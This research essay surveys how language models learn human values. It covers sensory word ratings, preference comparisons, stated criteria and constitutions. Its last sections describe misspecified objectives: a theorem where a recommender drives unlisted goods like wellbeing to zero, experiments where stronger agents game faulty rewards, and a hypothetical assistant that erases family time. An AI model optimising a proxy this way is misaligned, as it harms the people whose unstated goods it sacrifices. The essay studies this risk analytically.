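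A value learner therefore needs to predict what people want and to bring it up when it matters. Having the sensation would help mainly where people have written little about it. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone knows to offer strong painkillers, because thousands of patients have described the pain. If only ten people had ever had the condition, she might learn more from having it herself than from their case notes.

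### Ratings of words by people and models

Psychologists have collected large sets of ratings, known as norms, of how words relate to the body. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 English words from 0 to 5 for how much they experience what each word refers to through six senses and through action with five parts of the body. The six senses are the usual five and interoception, which covers sensations from inside the body, such as hunger. The Glasgow Norms cover other qualities, including valence, or how good or bad something is.

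*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared these norms with ratings of about 4,442 words by two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. The table gives the correlation between each OpenAI model's ratings and people's average ratings, where 1 means both put the words in the same order and 0 means no relation. Some figures come from an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023).

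| What people and models rated | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad it is | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| How exciting or calming it is | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much people experience it by seeing | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How much people experience it by moving a foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Xu and colleagues also checked whether models and people agree about which words are alike. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance count too. The distance between words $i$ and $j$ is

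$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_k (r_{ik} - r_{jk})^2}$$

where $r_{ik}$ is the rating of word $i$ on dimension $k$. The researchers calculated these distances for each person and each model and correlated the two sets. For the OpenAI models, the correlation was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for the senses than for qualities such as valence, but at least 0.20 lower for movement. For the Google models, it was more than 0.20 lower for both, with no significant difference between the senses and movement. The decline from sensation to movement therefore depends on the model.

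People also disagree with each other, so Xu and colleagues asked whether a model's ratings were as close to an individual person's as another person's would be. The models' ratings met this standard in 16 of 28 comparisons for non-sensory qualities, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six successes for the senses and movement came from GPT-4.

The researchers suggest two reasons why movement is so hard to learn from text. Learning about it may depend more on having a body, or people may describe it less, which is a form of reporting bias. For example, people write that they hugged someone but rarely add that they used their arms.

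Valence is the closest measure of value in these norms, and the models did best on it. The sensory ratings measure only how strongly people associate a thing with a sense. "Hug" and "handshake" would presumably both score high for touch, but in the lockdown survey by von Mohr et al., people wanted much more touch from friends than from colleagues. A system could match every Lancaster rating and still fail to predict which kind of touch people would miss.

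### Sensations that models rate well but leave out

The models in that study date from 2023 or soon after. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It compared what the models say about a word unprompted with how they rate the word when asked.

In the main experiment, each model listed four things it associated with each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might list a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. Another language model sorted the answers into four categories: sensation and movement, feelings and inner states, social matters, and mere word association. The researchers then checked whether, for example, the words that prompted people to list feelings also prompted the model to do so.

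The models mostly did not match people. The best correlation, averaged over the four categories, was about 0.37, whereas two separate groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. A second experiment, with 236 abstract words and different categories, gave similar results. All three leading models mentioned feelings and inner states substantially less often than people did and relied more on word association. They mentioned sensation and movement about as often as people did, but for different words.

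Larger models did no better. Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.27 with 4 billion parameters and 0.20 with 27 billion.

The comparison may be a little unfair to the models. The people in a group have led different lives, while ten runs of one model are more like one person answering ten times, and that person might also fall well short of 0.97. The main experiment used English translations of German words, though the second experiment suggests that translation isn't the main problem. The models may also have treated the task as a request for a definition.

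The results were very different when the same models were asked directly. They rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as taste and smell, emotion and morality, by saying how far they agreed with statements of the form "I relate this word to [dimension]". The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's. Chlapanis and colleagues estimate the human ceiling at about 0.89 in the main text and about 0.78 in an appendix, so the best model was either somewhat behind people or almost level with them.

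| Model | Free description | Direct rating | Senses (rated) | Movement (rated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.27 | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.49 |

A model that did not represent the link between a word and a feeling would do badly at both tasks, but most of these models did badly only when they had to supply the feeling themselves. In the terms used earlier, such goods are unprompted rather than absent. The new models also rate the senses well, so the weakness Xu and colleagues found there has largely gone, but movement remains difficult.

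The two tasks used different words, so the contrast is not exact, but the models' internals also provide some evidence. Chlapanis and colleagues searched two versions of Gemma for internal features whose activity correlated with people's ratings. For most dimensions, the best feature's correlation was 0.6 to 0.8. They found features for the senses even in the 4-billion-parameter version, whose own sensory ratings were no better than chance. Picking the best of many features inflates the correlations, and the researchers call this analysis exploratory. Still, a model may represent more about sensation than even its answers to direct questions show.

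If the tendency seen in the word-listing experiment also affects a model's advice, the model might compare two flats without mentioning that one has no bath, even if it could explain well why people enjoy a long soak. The experiment doesn't show what a model would leave out of its advice.

### Training on people's ratings

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's ratings by training it on the human Lancaster ratings for 2,358 words, then tested it on 1,572 others. The correlation between the model's pattern of word similarities and the human pattern rose from 0.19 before training to 0.72 after.

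The training words can hardly have taught the model what the other 1,572 things are like. It must already have represented much of what it needed, and the training taught it to express that information as ratings from 0 to 5. Before training, for example, the model rated "shouter" nearly the same for every sense and part of the body. Afterwards it rated hearing and the mouth highly, as people do.

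Training on Dutch words also raised the correlation for the English ratings to 0.58. The Dutch data covered only the senses, but the correlation for movement rose too, from 0.11 to 0.35. Taste improved least of the 11 dimensions tested, ending at 0.56. Wu and colleagues think this is because most words have almost no connection with taste, which leaves little variation to learn from.

The benefit depended heavily on the form of the training. Training the same model on multiple-choice questions about the senses, instead of ratings, hardly improved its ratings of individual words. This is a reason for caution about any single test of what a model has learned about the body. The study also didn't test whether training on ratings changed what the model brought up by itself, so a model that rates words very well might still fail to mention the bath.

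### What words carry about the senses

Text can convey a lot about how sensations relate to each other. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT models how similar two sensations are, using pairs of pitches, loudness levels, colours, consonants, tastes and timbres. Timbre is the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute playing the same note. The models' answers correlated with people's in all six modalities. They also reproduced the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, in which notes an octave apart lie close together. Marjieh and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound on the sensory information in language, since a better model might extract more.

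Models also do well on factual questions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, wrote multiple-choice questions such as which fruit has the roughest skin and whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. On the questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, the text-only model Qwen-Max got 87.9 per cent right, and seven graduate students got 88 per cent. Evidently, a model can learn from text that a pineapple's skin is rough.

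People who were born blind are the best human comparison, because nothing they hear or touch resembles colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared what 20 blind people and two groups of sighted people knew about how animals look. The groups gave broadly similar answers. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, blind and sighted participants agreed that elephants and rhinos are bigger than bears and cows, but only sighted participants judged bears bigger than cows. Yang and colleagues note that blind participants also had considerable difficulty sorting animals by colour.

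Few people mention that a bear is brown, so reporting bias would make animal colours difficult to learn if people learned them mainly by being told. In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, a reply to Kim and colleagues, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued that sighted people's talk doesn't help blind people learn typical animal colours.

But blind people can also work out how something looks from what it is for. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked people how many colours various objects were likely to have. Blind people expected a fairy tale book to have more colours than an instruction manual, and one explained that colours catch a child's attention. On average, a blind person's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted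 group, compared with 0.72 for a sighted person's. Estimates from a text-only version of GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.50 with people's.

GPT-4 explained its answer about the manual by referring to "most I've seen", though it had seen none. Sighted people often say such things about manuals, and the model learned from their writing. A model's claim to have had an experience is therefore poor evidence that it has had one.

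Similar reasoning could help with bodily goods. A system that has learned why people build saunas and pay for massages could infer that they enjoy heat and touch, even if few describe the feeling. However, blind people have a great advantage over a language model because they have enjoyed sensations themselves. A blind woman who has never seen a sunset has enjoyed music and warm sand, so she can imagine that a sunset gives her friends a comparable pleasure. A language model might make the same comparison, but only from other people's accounts.

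### What pictures and video add

Xu and colleagues used their ratings to test whether training on images helps. They measured how closely each dimension is related to vision in people's ratings, then compared this with how much the dimension improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which had also learned from images. The more visual dimensions tended to improve more, and the relation to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. From PaLM to Gemini, it accounted for about 26 per cent. Touch seemed to benefit as well, perhaps because things that feel rough often look rough.

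GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the images caused the improvement. Yang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, between text-only models and vision models built on them. Across four such pairs, vision raised accuracy by an average of only 2.3 percentage points. The best score on the visual questions was 61 per cent, again by the text-only Qwen-Max, while the graduate students got 85 per cent. Many of those questions were spatial puzzles, such as which way a 7 faces when turned, so they are a poor guide to whether pictures help with bodily goods. All the models also date from 2024 or earlier.

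*Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* tested whether models that learn from images pick up details that a sentence only implies. An egg in a frying pan, for example, has a different shape from an egg in its box. The models were sensitive to implied colour and shape, but not to size, orientation or volume.

Images may show bodily goods only from the outside. A photograph of a roast shows that the skin is crisp, but gives no direct information about the smell. A film of two people hugging shows how long the hug lasted and whether either of them pulled away, which is useful evidence about whether they wanted it, but it doesn't record the warmth or the pressure. Yang and colleagues suggest adding video, touch-sensor readings and motion capture to the training data, which would record some of what a photograph misses. These additions still wouldn't record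 what the hug meant to either person.

Effort and tiredness may be the hardest to learn about, because they change what other things are worth. A video of a woman carrying shopping upstairs would show how fast she climbed and perhaps that she was out of breath, but not how heavy the bags felt or how much she wanted to sit down at the top. Her kitchen chair looks the same in the morning and the evening, but she may want to sit in it far more in the evening. Unless she says she is tired, a system would have to infer it from what she has done that day.

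## Whether human feedback and written principles close the gap

Human feedback and written principles could each in theory supply some of what a corpus leaves out. A woman who has just carried her shopping upstairs may not tell anyone that she wants to sit down, but she would choose a chair over a walk. People giving feedback likewise only have to choose between two answers, not explain what makes one good. If they choose partly for reasons they can't put into words, a model trained on their choices might learn those reasons anyway. A constitution does depend on words, but a language model may already have learned a good deal about what those words refer to.

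### What a comparison can teach

A reward model gives each answer a score, $r$. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and Smart and colleagues list methods based on it among the usual techniques for aligning language models. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of three points gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

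Only the difference between the scores matters, and this limits what the reward model can learn. Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of the goods an answer takes into account, like the sum used earlier to separate absent from underweighted goods. Then

$$r(a) - r(b) = \sum_i w_i \big(x_i(a) - x_i(b)\big)$$

If some good $k$ is present to the same degree in both answers, $x_k(a) - x_k(b)$ is zero and its weight $w_k$ has no effect. If that happens in every pair, weights of 0, 5 and −5 fit the data equally well, and more comparisons of the same kind can't show which is right.

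Suppose a user asks whether to accept a better-paid job with evening shifts. Two answers discuss salary and commuting, one more clearly than the other, and neither mentions family dinners. The rater picks the clearer one, which gives evidence about the value of clarity but none about family dinners. The same would be true if both answers mentioned dinners equally well.

This is likely to happen often with goods that a model represents but rarely mentions, because the same model usually writes both answers. If it mentions dinners in a proportion $p$ of answers, the probability that exactly one answer in a pair mentions them is $2p(1-p)$. That is about 4 pairs in 100 when $p$ is 2 per cent, and about 2 in 1,000 when $p$ is 0.1 per cent. Even those pairs may be hard to interpret. If the answer that mentions dinners is always the longer one, the ratings don't show whether raters liked the dinners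 or the length.

Developers usually build real reward models from language models, so what a reward model learns about one good can affect how it scores related ones. If raters favour answers that mention the user's children, the model may also give higher scores to answers that mention eating with the children. That could be a sensible guess, but it depends on what the model learned about children and dinners from its corpus, and the raters' comparisons can't confirm it.

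Someone could fix the problem by choosing pairs that differ in the right way, but they would need to know which goods to vary. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make a similar point about preferences in general. The possible comparisons are endless, so somebody has to select a few. To find out whether a person values integrity, a researcher might ask about telling the truth when it would be unkind, but they would think of asking this only if they already had some idea of what integrity is.

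### What people compared in three datasets

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) examined which values appear in data that developers use for this kind of training. They drew up seven categories of value from articles in nine journals, mostly in philosophy. Five annotators gave one label to each of 6,501 items from a dataset of human comparisons that Anthropic released. They labelled 37 per cent as information seeking and 31 per cent as wisdom or knowledge, but only 6 per cent as well-being or peace and 3 per cent as justice or rights.

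Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole dataset and two others. The table gives the percentage of items the classifier put in three of the categories.

| Dataset | Wisdom or knowledge | Information seeking | Justice or rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, preferred answers | 33.84 | 31.71 | 1.76 |
| Anthropic, rejected answers | 33.71 | 31.82 | 1.76 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 78.17 | 5.67 | 0.04 |
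| Alpaca GPT-4 | 66.56 | 26.45 | 0.17 |

The paper concludes that the datasets lean heavily towards information and under-represent well-being, justice and other social values. But many of the labels seem to describe a conversation's topic more than what its participants valued. For example, a question about which branch of the armed forces has the most personnel is labelled as wisdom, and a request for the nearest place to get a flu vaccination is labelled as information seeking, although the person presumably wants to stay well. The classifier was also least accurate on well-being and empathy.

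The first two rows are almost identical, so the audit can't show which values raters rewarded. The classifier's input included the conversation before each answer, which is usually the same for the preferred answer and the rejected one. The input was also limited to 128 tokens per item, so it may have left out the part of a long conversation where the two versions differ. For WebGPT, Obi and colleagues used only the first of the two answers in each pair.

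The audit is better evidence about what people were asking. Most wanted facts or instructions, and few conversations concerned how to live. If a reward model is trained on few comparisons that involve rest or time with other people, the weight it gives those things will depend mostly on the language model it started from. However, all three datasets are several years old, and companies may now use a different mixture.

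Alignment research has paid little attention to such questions. Of the papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed, 79 per cent left values undefined, 82 per cent relied on preferences instead, and 91 per cent didn't identify whose values they meant. Only 29 of the 94 stated how many people had done the rating. Some of the review's other findings are shaky. For example, it reports that just 3 per cent of papers gave a "thick" account of values, one that places them in their social setting, but its annotators agreed on that question only 53 per cent of the time. They agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined value, and 86 per cent on whether it relied on preferences or principles.

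Smart and colleagues also found researchers replacing human raters with language models, because people are slow, expensive and inconsistent. This replacement matters more if people's choices reflect something their stated criteria leave out, because a model judging by those criteria would miss it.

### How much of a preference fits into words

The articulability gap is how much better a model trained on people's choices predicts those choices than a model limited to criteria stated in words or code. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, using 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments. About 16 million of the judgments are separate decisions, reviews or votes, and the rest come from totals such as the number of votes a text received. Their 42 prediction tasks cover mathematics, software, law, academic research,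 journalism, fiction and humour.

Nobody made these judgments for the study. Editors had accepted or rejected the texts, juries had given them prizes and readers had voted for them. For each task, Spangher and colleagues built three models:

- **Program model:** it could use only checks that a computer program can carry out, such as counting words or running the tests on a piece of software.
- **Criteria model:** it could also use criteria stated in words, such as "no stumbles read aloud; rhythm holds". A language model scored every text on every criterion.
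- **Full model:** it learned directly from the texts and people's choices, and also received the scores on the criteria.

They measured performance by how often a model ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing scores 0.5. For votes on short stories in a Reddit writing forum, the criteria model scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria therefore captured this share of what the full model could predict:

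$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} = \frac{0.165}{0.292} \approx 57\%$$

The other 43 per cent is the articulability gap for this task. The full model often failed to predict the votes, so the gap isn't 43 per cent of everything readers like about stories. Some of what the model missed must be chance or personal taste.

In software, mathematics, journalism and law, stated criteria captured at least 85 per cent of the predictable preference overall, although the gap reached 28 per cent on some software tasks and 26 per cent on some mathematics tasks. For humour, fiction and peer review, they captured 61 to 85 per cent. Criteria such as misdirection captured about 85 per cent of the predictable votes on a joke forum, though Spangher and colleagues had expected jokes to be among the hardest things to explain.

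Experts' selections were easier to put into words than crowds' votes. Lists of the best stories showed no gap. In academic research, criteria captured 64 per cent of what the full model could predict about prizes, 61 per cent for acceptance and 58 per cent for citations. Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgment, with a correlation of 0.46. Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's idea that some tacit knowledge belongs to groups. It could also be that prize juries choose in ways they can explain because they often have to defend their choices, while readers who vote for a story don't have to give a reason.

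### Whether better criteria would help

The researchers kept adding criteria to test whether they had failed to think of the right ones. On the story task, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimate that an endless search would raise it only to 0.668. The estimate uses a method that ecologists use to judge how many species they have missed. If nearly every fish in a new catch belongs to a species already on the list, few species are probably missing. Similarly, if a search for criteria mostly turns up old ones, the undiscovered ones would probably add little to the score.

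The best rewording of the criteria added at most 0.05 on any task, and a perfect language-model judge would have added an estimated 0.031 at most. Other ways of combining the scores made no difference. The gap was no larger for texts the full model might have seen in its original training than for later texts. The researchers could only partly reconstruct the full model's scores from the story criteria (a correlation of 0.56), and the part they couldn't reconstruct accounted for 85 per cent of the gap.

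The full model might also have learned things unrelated to quality, such as the time of day when somebody posted a story. As Spangher and colleagues removed such influences, its score on the story task fell from 0.79 towards 0.73. If the criteria model still scored 0.665, its share would rise from 57 to about 72 per cent. Their range for the unstated part of this task is 34 to 43 per cent, so the original 57 per cent probably understates how much words can capture.

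Two people also read 50 texts per task on which the full model and the criteria model strongly disagreed. The texts the full model preferred often stated their point clearly, had a twist or did something new. The readers could name these qualities but struggled to describe them further, and the qualities were hard for language models to detect. Part of the gap may therefore consist of criteria that people can state to each other but not yet to a machine.

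Language models proposed some of the study's criteria, and the rest came from existing guidelines and rubrics. No expert wrote any specifically for the study, so an experienced editor might have written better ones. Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge, but they have ruled out many other explanations, which makes it a reasonable guess.

### Stories and evenings

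The gap affected which texts the models picked. Given groups of texts from which people had chosen one, the full model picked that text more often than the criteria model did in 13 of 16 tasks. When the two models picked different research papers, the full model's choice was the more cited one 4.4 times as often as the criteria model's. For stories, the ratio was 1.5 to 1.

Spangher and colleagues then compared how the two models ranked texts written by language models and some written by people. On average, the full model's top-ranked text came at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top-ranked text came at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's. Choosing texts by stated criteria therefore seems to lose more of people's unstated preferences than choosing by the full model loses of the preferences they can state.

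For a prompt about a necromancer, for example, the criteria model's top-ranked story was a scene between a master and an apprentice, about half of it dialogue. The full model ranked a first-person account with no dialogue higher. Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria model favoured escalation and payoff, while the full model favoured rhythm, ambiguity and voice.

Nobody asked readers which of these generated stories they preferred, so both models could be wrong. The researchers also didn't train a language model to score well with either of them. The comparison shows how training on stated criteria could push a language model away from what people like, but not how far.

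All the items in the study are texts, which is a serious limit for a value learner. Someone who votes for a story has read it, but someone who compares two answers about an evening job has only read about two ways of living, without having lived either. The gap could be larger for family dinners than for stories, because hardly anyone has written guidelines for a good dinner, or smaller, because most people can say what they like about dinner if asked. To find out, researchers would need to record people's choices between real evenings and the reasons they give.

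Paid comparisons may also capture less than the choices in this study. Spangher and colleagues warn that people who know they are being observed tend to choose for reasons they can state. A contractor with written guidelines has even more reason to do so.

Not everything that people leave unsaid is worth learning. Edelman and colleagues object that preference data mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. If a man puts his career before his family, the choice looks the same whether he is ambitious or afraid of his boss. A model that predicted his choices perfectly could keep helping him work through dinner when he would rather be at home.

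### Values as text

Developers can try to avoid such mistakes by writing down what they want. One version of this, which Edelman and colleagues call "values-as-text", is to state values in ordinary language without explaining what a value is or how one relates to another. Suppose developers write in a model's constitution that it should be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. "Helpful" could mean giving the answers so that the student passes, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers.

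They think this makes a model's behaviour hard to predict or correct. If it gives harmful advice, its developers may not know whether it misread "helpful", misread "safe" or combined the two badly. Testing it under two principles doesn't show what it will do when someone adds a third. Adding "but be safe" might stop the harm but also make the model refuse all medical questions. Free text also allows slogans. When groups write principles together, some people contribute phrases such as "Family Values", which could stand for a view about childcare or just for a political side.

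The exam example is less damaging than it looks, because a new teaching assistant told only to be helpful would face the same choice, and she would probably work out that an exam is supposed to test the student. Edelman and colleagues accept that language models have become remarkably good at interpreting ordinary language, but they object that nobody can verify that a model will keep doing so correctly. That objection is fair, though it applies equally to a model trained on human choices.

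They would rather represent values with more structure, including the reasons behind them, and moral graphs are one attempt at this. They admit that this work is still mostly theoretical. More structure would help to distinguish values from slogans, and might show that a user who asks about health wants vitality more than a long life. It would help less with goods that people take for granted, such as unhurried dinners, because a graph, like a list, will omit them if nobody thinks to mention them.

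### Judgment in Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies more on judgment than on rules. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways, and that to cope with new situations they should "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". During training, Claude uses the document to criticise and revise its own answers.

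In Claude's constitution, good values mean care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them, which is close to Aristotle's *phronesis*. A passage that thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* puts ethical practice ahead of theory. Anthropic wants Claude to know how to be ethical in a particular situation, and hopes it can do this without first settling difficult philosophical questions, as people can. The constitution also includes some hard constraints and a general priority on safety, mainly because Anthropic worries that its attempts to give Claude good values may fail.

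This approach accommodates McDowell's objection, since it doesn't require anyone to write a complete code of kindness. But asking for practical wisdom in a text doesn't supply it, just as telling a dinner guest to be tactful doesn't teach him how. According to the constitution, Claude's behaviour may not always match what the document describes.

Outsiders can't easily tell how the constitution changes the model. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany finds it unclear why Anthropic describes Claude as the main audience when parts of the text seem meant for people, and asks for more openness about how this affects the way Claude internalises it. Anthropic says several Claude models contributed to the constitution. They may have improved it, but a model that doesn't mention quiet evenings unless asked would be little help in noticing that a draft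 had left them out.

### Short texts and what a reader already knows

A parent's note to a regular babysitter might read "usual bedtime, she's had a hard day". The parent can leave out the bath, the two stories and the light in the hall because the babysitter has put the child to bed before, but a new babysitter would need several pages of instructions.

A constitution can work in the same way if a language model already represents much of what the words refer to. A phrase such as "care about the user's wellbeing" could then convey much that the constitution doesn't spell out. Anthropic's expectation that Claude will reason with human concepts by default depends on this.

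Spangher and colleagues' results give this defence some support. One of their criteria for jokes was "virality/shareability", and scores on it alone predicted votes better than chance, at 0.613. Applying that criterion requires knowing what people pass on to their friends, so the language model that did the scoring must have supplied that knowledge. For humour, programs could capture only about a third of what the stated criteria captured. The researchers conclude that how much people can put into words depends on who reads those words. But the benefit of a better reader is limited if even a perfect judge would have added no more than 0.031 on any task.

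Naming a concept in a written principle also doesn't correct the model's understanding of it. If a model learned from its corpus that wellbeing is mostly about therapy, exercise and avoiding disaster, an instruction to care about wellbeing will lead it to those things. The instruction won't add a good that the model doesn't represent, and it won't fix the weight of one that the model underweights unless it specifies how much that good matters.

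The gap is most likely to close for unprompted goods, because a general instruction such as "consider what the person might lose and hasn't mentioned" can bring them up without naming each one. Researchers could test this by giving the same model 200 questions like the one about the evening job, with and without the instruction. They could count the goods mentioned in each answer and ask people who had faced such decisions which reminders they would have wanted. Some reminders would be tiresome, since a person with three children already knows that evening shifts clash with bedtime.

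Such a sentence might also make human feedback more informative. If it raised the share of answers that mention dinners from 2 to 30 per cent, the share of pairs in which only one answer mentions them would rise from 4 to 42 per cent. The weight given to dinners would then cancel out in fewer comparisons, and raters who cared about dinners could begin to affect it. These raters would have to be people, because a language model comparing the answers under the same constitution would mostly apply the weight it had already learned from text.

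## What happens when a system acts on values with something missing

If a model leaves family dinners out of its advice about an evening job, the harm is limited, because the user has eaten those dinners and may think of them before he signs the contract. The harm can be greater if he gives the same model control of his calendar and asks it to help him earn more and get fit. Every hour the model gives to one activity comes from another, and if the dinner hour looks empty, it is the easiest place to put a gym session. The model can remove dinner from his week without giving it a negative value, just by finding another use for the time.

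When a model acts on its own, goods that it represents but considers only when asked also become more like goods it doesn't represent at all. For example, nobody asks about dinners when the model plans a week by itself, so it may give them no more time than if it didn't represent them.

### Dividing sixteen hours

Suppose a man divides his 16 waking hours between work, hobbies, rest and time with his family. He values all four equally, and each is worth the square root of the hours he gives it, so the first hour of anything is worth more than the fifth. An assistant plans his day by maximising

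$$\sum_i w_i \sqrt{h_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i h_i = 16$$

where $h_i$ is the time for good $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight the assistant gives it. At the best plan, the last minute of each good adds the same amount, which makes $h_i$ proportional to $w_i^2$. A good with a quarter of its proper weight therefore gets a sixteenth as much time as each of the others.

The table shows each plan's score under the man's real values. The last column shows what the score would be if the four square roots were multiplied instead of added.

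| Weight on family time | Each other good | Family time | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 h | 4 h | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| A quarter of the correct weight | 5 h 13 min | 20 min | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Zero | 5 h 20 min | 0 | 6.9 | 0 |

If the values are added together, a day without family time is worth 13 per cent less to the man than his best possible day, and the extra work, hobbies and rest make up for much of the loss. Spending 20 minutes with his family recovers nearly half of that 13 per cent. If the values are multiplied, a day with 20 minutes of family time is worth 57 per cent less than his best possible day, and a day with none is worth nothing.

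Underweighting has such a mild effect only because the assistant accounts for diminishing returns. If it valued every hour spent on a good equally, it would give all 16 hours to the good with the highest weight. A slightly underweighted good would get no time, as if it were absent.

Real lives are more like the sum for some goods and more like the product for others. Someone who never sleeps can't enjoy much else, but people who lost nearly all friendly touch in 2020 did not lose the value of everything else. Family dinners probably fall somewhere in between, since a man who never sees his children may also get less out of the money he earns for them.

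### A theorem about incomplete objectives

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when an incomplete objective is bound to do harm. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. The person can list only some of the attributes and gives a robot an objective that depends on those alone. The robot then keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective, as far as resources allow.

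If the robot settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute ends up at its minimum. If any of them were higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the resources to raise a listed attribute. Family time fell to its minimum this way in the last row of the table.

That outcome need not be terrible, since the minimum might be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it is. Choose any level of utility $u$, however low, and consider the states that are both possible and worth at least $u$ to the person:

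$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

Here $s$ is a state of the world, $U$ is the person's utility and $C(s) \le 0$ means there are enough resources for that state. The theorem requires this set to be compact for every $u$. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must either be impossible or bring the person's utility below $u$. If this holds and an unlisted attribute can fall low enough, the robot will eventually bring the person's utility down to $u$ or below.

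The proof relies on the set being compact, which means that one of its states scores highest on the robot's objective. The robot can beat that score by taking still more from an unlisted attribute. The new state is then outside the set, and since it is possible, it must be worth less than $u$.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's objective, partly because wellbeing is hard to measure. Suppose the website starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for the other two, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources, it could pass through 5 for each,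 which gives the best possible total of 20, and anyone who checked at that point would think it was working very well. It then continues to about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the other two, for a total of 14.1.

The loss stops there because a negative value would also use up the budget. The man with the assistant has a similar limit, since his time with his family can't fall below zero. The theorem's losses are unlimited only if some attribute can get worse without limit. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) made roughly this point, writing that the robot can do arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. The conference's meta-review also recorded doubts about how far the results apply to current systems. The theorem concerns goods that are missing from the objective, so it doesn't directly cover a good that is listed with too little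 weight.

Experiments support the general worry that better optimisation can make a flawed objective more harmful. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan and colleagues, 2021) varied the capabilities of agents trained on faulty rewards. More capable agents typically scored higher on the stated reward and lower on the true one. Sometimes the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold, which meant that a weaker system's good results did not reliably predict a stronger system's.

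### Is human value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, made the much stronger claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future not shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morals would contain "almost nothing of worth". His main example is a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.

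In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a mind has the right feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has helped a friend when there is no friend. He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, though not that every omission would. He also denies that any intelligent system would develop boredom by itself. Most systems that maximise something would explore for a while and then repeat the best option they had found.

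This applies the product in the last column of the table to the whole future. It also shows why a system can miss a value without leaving out any activity. An assistant that had learned a family's favourite supper but not their wish for variety might order lasagne every night. The family would soon stop wanting to eat it, even though nothing on the list of goods would be at zero.

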